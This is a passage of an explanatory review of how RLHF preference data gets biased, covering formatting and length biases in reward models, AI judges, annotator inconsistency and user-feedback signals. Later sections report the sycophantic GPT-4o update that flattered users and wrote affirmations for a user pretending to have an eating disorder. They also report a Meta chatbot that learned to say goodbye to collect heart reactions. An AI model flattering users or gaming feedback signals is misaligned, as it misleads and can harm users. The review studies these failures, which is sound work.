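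A reward model needs very few examples to learn such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer containing the feature they were testing from a dataset, then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted one marked as better. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%, and its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. In experiments with randomly flipped labels, noise spread over the whole dataset had a milder effect. The added pairs all favored the formatted answer, and nothing else in the data contradicted them.

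The bias grew again when the researchers used these reward models to train chatbots. Bold text and lists became more common in the chatbots' answers, even with the reward model whose training data had contained neither. The increase was larger when the chatbot kept generating new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned once from a fixed set. With the first method, 20,000 pairs produced about as much bias as 60,000 did with the second. A chatbot that keeps generating new answers has more chances to produce features that the reward model scores too highly.

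### Whether comparisons are to blame

Two of the human results count against the idea that comparisons, which developers often collect, cause the preference for longer, more confident answers. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study gave ratings and marked errors, and a confident tone still misled them, although they always had a second text on the screen. Annotators for Stiennon and colleagues also scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. Scores rose with length for all ten sources of summaries, by between 0.14 and 1.28 points for every 100 extra characters. Part of that increase was deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article, but part of the preference for length in comparisons is deserved for the same reason.

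These results show that ratings are also vulnerable, but they don't show which format is worse. The clearest comparison of the two formats used AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models from the Llama and Qwen families judge the same answers, either by comparing two answers or by rating each from 1 to 7.

The first test used 400 prompts. Each asked a question and set three formatting rules that a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs or certain keywords. The researchers produced an answer that followed all three rules and then rewrote it in a more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering style. They told the judges to consider only the formatting rules, so the right verdict was a tie. Judges could declare a tie by choosing that option in a comparison or by giving both answers the same rating.

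The second test used real conversations from MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. Each judge first chose between two answers. The researchers then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes, and counted how often the judge switched to the rewritten answer.

| AI judge | Ties between equally good answers, comparing | Ties between equally good answers, rating | Verdicts changed by the rewrite, comparing | Verdicts changed by the rewrite, rating |
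|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% | 32.3% | 8.9% |

On average, the rewrite changed about 35% of comparisons and 9% of ratings. The three styles had almost equal effects, and larger judges were no less affected than smaller ones. There was no neutral rewrite to compare with, so some of the changes may reflect clearer writing, or judgments that would have changed anyway. This problem affects both formats, but probably comparisons more, because even the smallest difference decides the winner.

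#### Stability and ties

Ratings could also be more stable just because they are coarser. Suppose a judge values one answer at 5.3 points and another at 5.1, and rewriting the second in a more assertive tone adds 0.3. In a comparison, the judge switches to the second answer. If the judge rates in whole numbers instead, both answers get a 5 before and after the rewrite. The tone still influences the judge, but the ratings are too coarse to show it or to distinguish the two answers. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change a verdict, but its ratings would be useless for training.

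The same reasoning applies to the ties. When two answers are equally good, a tie is correct, and evaluators who nearly always pick a winner when comparing them are reporting a difference that doesn't exist. But a test that uses only equally good answers can't show whether the ratings would reflect a real difference.

Tripathi and colleagues ran a third test that helps to settle this. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, and counted how often the two larger judges ranked the better answer first. Ties counted as failures, so a coarse scale could not do well just by producing them. Before any change of style, the judges usually identified the better answer in both comparisons and ratings, especially when the other answer broke several rules. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy in comparisons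 fell sharply, particularly if that answer broke only one or two rules, while accuracy in ratings barely changed.

At least for this task, ties therefore don't fully explain the advantage of ratings. Ratings suit formatting rules because a judge can check them in one answer without seeing the other, and breaking one rule out of three is a large fault. If two essays differed slightly in clarity, a judge might well rate them equally but pick the better one in a direct comparison. Tripathi and colleagues note that ratings can miss subtle differences and recommend them mainly for tasks such as following instructions or answering correctly.

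Another weakness of rankings is that the order of two answers can depend on which other answers are ranked with them. When two Llama 3 models ranked three answers at once, replacing the third answer with a different one reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. This can't happen when a judge rates each answer by itself.

#### From AI judges to people

People may not show the same gap. The AI judges tied far more often when rating than when comparing, but the two rates were closer in Bansal and colleagues' human data, where 41% of pairs tied under ratings and 31% under comparisons. Those pairs were not matched in quality, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people declare ties in comparisons more often than these models do, even on a form that discouraged ties. People also did not favor emojis and links as GPT-4 did.

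On the other hand, when comparing two answers, Bansal and colleagues' annotators mostly judged them against each other, which would make a difference in style more noticeable. A direct test would show people a plain answer and an assertive version of it, with some people comparing the two and others rating one each. Until someone runs that test, the gap between 35% and 9% is a finding only about AI judges. It still matters in practice, because AI judges now supply much of the feedback used in training and most of the verdicts on automated leaderboards. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons and less in one based on ratings.

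Asking for several specific ratings may further reduce the preference for longer answers. In the GPT-4 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues examined, the preferred answers were 36% longer than the others. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, the answers with the higher average were only 13% longer. The researchers suggest that the separate questions direct attention away from format. But the two datasets also contain different answers, so the separate questions may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

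### Corrections and their costs

The easiest correction changes only the evaluation. Stiennon and colleagues used a regression to estimate which system would win at equal length, and the AlpacaEval leaderboard now has a length-controlled version too. This removes the incentive to climb a leaderboard by padding answers, but it leaves the reward model unchanged. It also treats all the benefit of length as undeserved, so a model that wrote longer answers because it included a necessary warning would lose credit for the warning.

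Developers can also subtract points for length during training, but this was hard to get right in 2023. When Singhal and colleagues tried it, training failed to raise the reward on two of their three datasets. Rescaling the rewards to a standard spread worked better on WebGPT, where answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and AI judges chose the shorter and longer answers almost equally often. On RLCD, rescaling also shortened the answers, but they won only 41% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training.

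Another approach is to balance the data by removing pairs until longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. The results depended on what the reward model could learn besides length. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, at 0.62. Balancing worked only on Stack. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62% there, but the chatbot trained with it wrote shorter answers than before training, and AI judges preferred it to the ordinary version 57% of the time.

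Balancing the labels may not remove a reward model's preference for length, because that preference does not come from the labels alone. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained reward models on a dataset in which the preferred answers averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, counting the prompt. An ordinary reward model still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.53 between length and score on a separate test.

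Their method, DIR, works on the reward model's internal representation of the answers. A small classifier tries to tell from that representation which of two answers is longer. The reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices while making the classifier's task as hard as possible. In the notation of information theory, the goal is to maximise

$$I(\text{predicted choice};\ \text{prompt and answers}) - \lambda\, I(\text{predicted choice};\ b),$$

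where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $b$ records which answer is longer, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to suppress that information. Earlier methods mostly penalised the correlation between reward and length, which misses any relationship that is not a straight line.

The correlation fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, although some of the remaining correlation may be justified if the longer answers in the test were better. The effect on a chatbot was clearer. Training Llama 3.1 8B with DIR shortened its answers to difficult user requests from an average of 754 tokens to 679, and an AI judge preferred them to the original model's answers 54.3% of the time.

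Li and colleagues also report that the average score on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 62.8 to 66.2. About three quarters of that gain came from a single quiz, TriviaQA, while the score on a reading comprehension test fell from 66.5 to 62.0. With a different starting model, the average rose by a similar amount and the gains were spread more evenly. Subtracting a thousandth of a point per token from the reward lowered the average to 61.4, which is worse than with no training. It also lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 83.9 to 76.0, perhaps because a model needs enough tokens to work through a problem.

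For formatting, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that adds two scores to produce the reward. Training pushes the first score to be uncorrelated with the amount of bold text or the number of list items, and the second to capture whatever is correlated with them. The developer can then discard the second score. The table compares this method with DIR and with deleting every pair that contains the formatting. The first two columns show how often each reward model preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer, so 50% is ideal. The other columns show accuracy on four parts of RewardBench, excluding pairs in which formatting could reveal the correct answer.

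| Reward model | Bold text | Lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores (Zhang and colleagues) | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| DIR (Li and colleagues) | 51.2% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 80.1% | 89.6% | 92.2% |

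Deleting pairs removes the bias but discards 57% of the data and lowers accuracy on all four parts of the test. The two-score method barely lowers accuracy. DIR looks better still on three of the four parts, though it loses five points on ordinary chat. But the first three rows in Li and colleagues' paper were apparently copied from the earlier paper, since the figures match to the decimal. DIR used a newer version of Llama, which may account for some of its lead.

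Both methods work only on features that the developer has thought to measure. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a reward model whose developers had retrained an earlier model to remove several known biases, not including formatting. The earlier model preferred the version with a list 68.5% of the time, and OffsetBias preferred it 84% of the time.

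## Changing the question or the screen within one format

A developer who has chosen comparisons still has to word the question, design the screen and train the annotators. Each decision can change which option people pick, even when the options and the people's goals stay the same.

### Two ways to judge a path

People who compare the movements of a robot or a simulated vehicle usually watch short clips that stop partway through the task. They can judge a clip by what happens in it or by how good the decisions in it were. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this difference with a delivery game on a grid in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). In a simplified version of the game, the van loses one point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination.

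Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination. In clip A, it drives away for three moves, picking up a coin, and ends eight moves from the destination with no coins on the way back. In clip B, it drives straight towards the destination for three moves and ends two moves from it.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned during the clip | −2 | −3 |
| Most the van can still earn afterwards | 42 | 48 |
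| Best possible final score | 40 | 45 |
| Shortfall from the best route, which scores 45 | 5 | 0 |

The first row is the partial return, which favours A. The last row is the regret, which favours B. In symbols, if $r_t$ is the reward for move $t$ and $V^*(s)$ is the most the van can still earn from position $s$, then

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t, \qquad \text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

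The Bradley–Terry formula can use either partial return or regret. A person who compares partial returns picks A 73% of the time, and one who compares regrets picks B 99% of the time. For a single move, regret is the negative of the advantage that COACH uses, except that regret compares the move with the best possible behaviour instead of the agent's usual behaviour.

Most methods for learning from comparisons assume that people judge clips by partial return. If an annotator instead picks B because it is the better decision, the learner will infer that the moves in B earned more than those in A, perhaps because coins are bad. If both clips had continued until the van arrived, the two rules would have favored the same clip. The rules also mostly give the same result when annotators compare single chatbot answers, because the learner treats each answer as one complete step. They can differ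 again when people compare parts of a longer task.

### New numbers, new training and a new question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the game's point values before asking for comparisons, so the researchers knew the correct reward and could check which rule the participants' choices followed.

In the first experiment, 42 online workers saw two paths and answered "Which shows better behavior?" Another 39 also saw each path's partial return, and 43 others saw each path's regret. Nobody told them to use these numbers. The experiment tested how easily a screen can influence people. In practice, a developer could not display the numbers, because calculating them requires the reward the developer is trying to learn.

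The second experiment replaced the numbers with training. Ten people learned to work out the partial return and ten learned to work out the regret, and both groups got feedback as they practised on pairs of paths. The question then named the quantity they had learned, for example "which path has the highest score so far?" In the third experiment, people had the same training but then compared paths in a different game, with a spaceship and new point values.

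The fourth experiment changed only the question. The ordinary version was "Which path do you prefer?" One alternative, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", was meant to encourage people to use partial return. The other, "Which path reflects better decision-making?", was meant to encourage them to use regret.

The table shows how often people picked the path each rule favours. The last column shows whether a learner that assumed the same rule recovered a good reward more often than it did from the ordinary group's choices.

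| What changed | Intended rule | People (changed / ordinary) | Fit, ordinary version | Fit, changed version | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training in another game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
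| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

With the ordinary question, people's choices fitted regret better than the usual assumption, partial return, in all four experiments. Displaying the numbers had a large effect. Changing the question moved choices about ten percentage points towards partial return but did not significantly change their fit with regret, perhaps because people were already thinking in terms of regret.

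The evidence on wording is thin. Nine people per group supplied about 440 choices, and the statistical tests treated those choices as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers also excluded 33 of the experiment's 60 participants for failing a comprehension test or preferring a path that ended in a crash. The results therefore describe people who understood the game well, and annotators who are less sure of their task might respond differently.

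The effects on learned rewards are harder to judge. The researchers divided the choices into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward from each, and counted how often a van that followed the reward came close to the best possible score. They compared the resulting curves by eye. In the spaceship game, the learned reward improved after people were trained in regret, even though their choices had not moved towards it, so some of these improvements may be due to chance.

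In one case, people followed the intended rule more closely but the learned reward got worse, probably because the pairs of clips left out information the learner needed. Almost all the clips were three moves long. If a learner adds half a point to the value of every move, both clips in a pair gain 1.5 points and the predicted preference stays the same. The choices therefore can't show whether moving adds or subtracts points, and a van that earns points for moving may never finish, as in Knox and Stone's loops of praise. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reached the destination early, the learner recovered a good reward more often.

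A fifth experiment shows how hard it is to predict a question's effect. The researchers added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so a good decision can turn out badly. They asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to the points earned and where the van ended up. Their choices fitted a rule based on those two things about as well as the choices of people asked the ordinary question, but fitted regret significantly better.

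Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that these changes affect only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is reasonable for a game whose point values everyone has just learned, but less certain for chatbot answers, where annotators bring their own idea of what is good and a question could change which considerations they think matter. A developer can also get people to answer the question that suits the algorithm even though they may think it is the wrong question. Even in the game, people who had learned to go by partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people who had learned to use regret.

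### Swapping people's choices

If a few words can change people's choices, they may not hold those choices very firmly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this by secretly swapping the choices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some comparisons, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per worker, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

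Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. They first found it with photographs of faces, where people noticed 13% of swaps when they happened.

Wu then used AI models to sort the reasons by which answer they fitted, and checked the results by hand.

| What people wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
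| The answer shown was not the one they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected | 21.0% |
| Reasons too vague to match to either answer | 35.5% |

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised the rejected answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

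People defended an answer they had rejected in about a fifth of the swaps. More often, their reasons still matched their original choice, which suggests they remembered what they had liked and didn't read the new page closely. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap at the time described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. So the 91% is the share of swaps that people let pass, and the share they failed to notice must be lower.

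The result supports the view that people hold many of these choices weakly. It also suggests that asking annotators to confirm their choices on a later page would catch few recording errors, at least if the page shows only one answer. But the 91% figure is not an error rate for ordinary labels, because the participants had already made their choices when the swap occurred, and a normal system would have recorded those choices correctly. Someone can also have a good reason for preferring one of two short answers and forget a moment later which was which. Repeating the comparison is a better test of whether the preference is stable, and in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* people made the same choice again 68% of the time.

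Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI judges by falsely telling each one, in a calm follow-up message, that it had preferred the other answer. Nine judges accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Their earlier explanations were still in the conversation, which made the error easy to spot. When the first reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, although six models still almost always caught the error. Open disagreement had a stronger effect. When the message correctly stated the judge's choice but called the other answer much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical judge switched to the other answer 91% of the time.

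### Swapping labels in the training data

In a separate experiment with no human participants, Wu reversed the labels on a random share of the same Anthropic dataset's training pairs, which number about 160,000. Wu then trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The shares reversed did not come from the human study.

The measure was the reward margin, the average difference in reward between the preferred and rejected answers on unaltered test pairs. Wu estimates that the margin halves when 16% of the labels are swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy fell much more slowly. In the smaller model it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

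The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this difference. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a lead of 2.2 points. After a developer swaps a fifth of the labels at random, A wins

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.0. The lead has more than halved, but A is still ahead, and accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found the same pattern of steady accuracy and fading confidence.

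A smaller margin is not harmful by itself, because best-of-n selection also depends only on the order of the scores. The more worrying change is that this order came to depend more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With half swapped, it fell back to 0.15 as the scores bunched together near zero, but the correlation between the ranks of length and reward was 0.39. At that point the labels no longer favoured either answer, so here too the preference for length did not come from the labels alone.

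Wu also had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection improved the answers, and with 50% swapped, it was no better than picking at random. But every reward model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test shows how far the other models moved away from that one, and people might have judged the answers differently.

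It also matters which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Wu argues that choice blindness is also most likely on close pairs. The evidence comes from the AI judges, which accepted a false account more readily when their first preference was weak, but nobody measured how strongly the human participants preferred their choices.

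Software errors do cause large-scale swaps. Wu describes a scoring bug that went undetected for months in UltraFeedback, the dataset of GPT-4 ratings. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Absent, constructed and genuine preferences

A person might change an answer because they have no opinion, because the question made them think of a different consideration, or because they misread the screen. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers need to tell these cases apart.

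An absent preference, which survey researchers call a non-attitude, is an answer from someone who has no view but has to give one. In the researchers' example, an annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One annotator scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, possibly because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across different wordings, and fits the person's other views. The researchers treat misreadings as a separate problem, which better instructions may fix.

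One study measured inconsistency in two public datasets, PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which they score the harmfulness of requests. Both use scales of about 100 points. A pair of scores counted as inconsistent if the same annotator scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This was true of 19.9% of the pairs from PRISM and 35.7% of those from PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is uncertain, because a check in the paper's appendix found a rate of about 55% in a much larger set of pairs.

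The researchers then classified 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator had given different scores to the same answer to the same prompt. They judged 25 to be absent preferences, 14 constructed preferences, four misreadings and one a genuine but unsettled view. These numbers depend heavily on their judgement of which topics people could have opinions about. For example, they classified every inconsistent score for a greeting as an absent preference because they could not think of a reason to prefer one greeting to another. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so the proportions don't apply to the dataset as a whole.

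PluriHarms gives clearer evidence about wording, since it includes three pairs of requests that the researchers consider equivalent. Across the three pairs, 16.7% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs show why the distinction between random and systematic error matters:

| Pair of requests | Scores more than 30 points apart | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
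|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent on both pairs of requests. For the app, their changes cancelled out, so the average barely moved. For the reactor, people rated one wording 15 points more harmful on average, and asking more people would not remove that difference. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some people may have seen a real difference between the reactor wordings, since one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown.

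#### The 18.6% of harm labels that flipped

To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{average variance of } a\text{'s scores in random sets of the same size}}.$$

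A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's scores within a theme vary about as much as scores for a random mix of requests. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the annotator has a settled view of the theme.

The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio and simulated panels of five, calling a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent half flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. According to their appendix, the majority label differed from that of panels drawn from everyone for 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The researchers don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. If 18.6% combines both counts, filtering out the less consistent half flipped the label for only about 11% of requests.

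The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Filtering out the less consistent half therefore makes the labels stricter, raising the overall average by about half that gap. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency skews scores in one direction and will not average out.

That conclusion depends on whether the ratio measures inconsistency. Requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives a mild question about self-harm 20 and a dangerous one 90 will have a high variance in that theme, even if they would give the same scores a week later. Someone who scores everything about self-harm close to 100 will have a low one. The measure may therefore favour strict annotators over those who distinguish mild requests from dangerous ones, which would explain at least part of the 13-point difference.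 The flipped labels show that the choice of annotators can change the verdict on borderline requests, but not that the stricter verdict is right. The researchers also did not train a reward model to see whether filtering improves it.

#### Variable choices can still be useful

A common reply is that people's choices can be useful even when their opinions are not fixed. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of situations has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent as a score difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for constructed preferences when the variation comes from legitimate considerations. They say it fails when people have no preference, or when their answers vary with something the model should not learn, such as the wording or the order of the options.

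Annotators' lack of a preference is probably the less serious of these two problems. They add only random error if they answer at random, but the error becomes systematic if they fall back on the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer.

Wording is harder to deal with, because averaging over situations only helps if the situations vary, and a developer normally shows every annotator the same question on the same screen. If the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moves people towards partial return, it does so throughout the dataset, and averaging does not reduce the effect.

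Developers can check whether wording affects answers by giving half the annotators one wording of an item and the other half an equivalent wording, which Ghafouri and colleagues suggest because it needs no extra labels. They also recommend an "unsure" option, since answers to opinion surveys change greatly when people can say that they don't know. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues instead ruled out ties. That may bring out weak preferences, but it also makes annotators who have no preference choose a response.

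### The annotator's condition

Working conditions may change people's answers even if the question and screen stay the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for one such effect. The hypothesis is that annotators under prolonged strain, for example after reading many distressing conversations, come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user over answers that move on to practical help.

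The paper uses two made-up figures to illustrate how a modest effect could reach the reward model. If annotators make 20% of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The reward model would then score comforting answers 0.12 higher, which is small for any one pair but repeated across every conversation of that kind. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain changes the comparisons people make for RLHF.

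The version of the paper dated 30 September 2026 reports no results from the audit's pilot, only a plan to put 200 prompts to three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, and measure how comforting the answers are. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training, so even a clear result would not show how strain affects human annotators. Testing that directly would require companies' records of what each annotator had read and for how long, or an experiment comparing people's choices under different working conditions.

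## Thumbs-up data and the ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

Chatbot companies pay annotators to judge the answers they are shown. They also collect ratings from ordinary users, who can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer or react with an emoji. These ratings cost almost nothing and come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on such ratings.

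### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

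The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which involve no users, and the small number of users who then tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model that had learned to collect thumbs-ups would score well for that reason alone. Bansal and colleagues' experiment suggested a similar risk when developers use comparisons for both training and testing.

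Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no pre-launch test for it. The company chose to rely on good results from users over its testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### How much OpenAI attributed to thumbs data

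OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and mentioned thumbs data only as one of the signals it uses to teach its models how to behave.

The second, on 2 May, described an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. These included an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting it. OpenAI said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

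OpenAI gave no figures for any of these changes and did not report training the same model without the thumbs signal. Thumbs data probably contributed, but the size of its effect is therefore unknown.

An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.5 points higher than a flattering one, and two changes each add 0.3 points to the flattering answer. The honest answer still leads by 0.2 points with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training pushes the model towards it.

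Later evidence makes it plausible that memory also contributed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models a profile of the user directly before the user's message. The profile added seven percentage points to the rate at which models agreed with claims they should have challenged.

OpenAI promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, to test for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

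### What a click leaves out

A thumbs-up is a rating on a two-level scale, but users give it in very different circumstances from paid annotators. If a chatbot praises a weak business plan, the user doesn't see an alternative answer that points out the flaw. The lack of a comparison may be the smallest problem, since the AI judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study were less swayed by a flattering style when they rated answers one at a time than when they compared them. The user also rates the answer before finding out whether the plan works, and wants to hear that it will.

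*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. An AI classifier flagged conversations in which the assistant risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief that they were being persecuted or by scripting a break-up message. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

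The pattern changed when users recognised the harm. Approval was well below average when the transcript showed that the user had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice or moral judgement, often with signs of regret. It was above average when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. People can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious assistant.

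Users also choose whether to click at all, which can reverse the apparent order of two answers. Suppose an honest answer satisfies 80% of users and a flattering one satisfies 60%. If 1% of users click whatever they think, the honest answer gets 80% thumbs-ups. If flattery delights the people it works on, so that 4% of them click while only 1% of the others do, the flattering answer gets

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.04}{0.6 \times 0.04 + 0.4 \times 0.01} = 86\%.$$

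More clicks would not correct this. Trainers who score live agents also lean towards praise, but at least the researchers know who is scoring.

### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows, in an experiment with real users, how much the timing of clicks can matter. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's AI assistant would react to a message with a heart, which users do for about 0.1% of messages. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, whereas TAMER ignores a lack of feedback.

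They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

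The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so users may not have noticed a drop of the same size. The 9.7% increase is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

Users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Comparing two answers at the same point in a conversation would avoid much of this error, because both answers would be equally close to the end.

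The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Answer length hardly changed, because the team had checked that the reward model did not favour longer answers.

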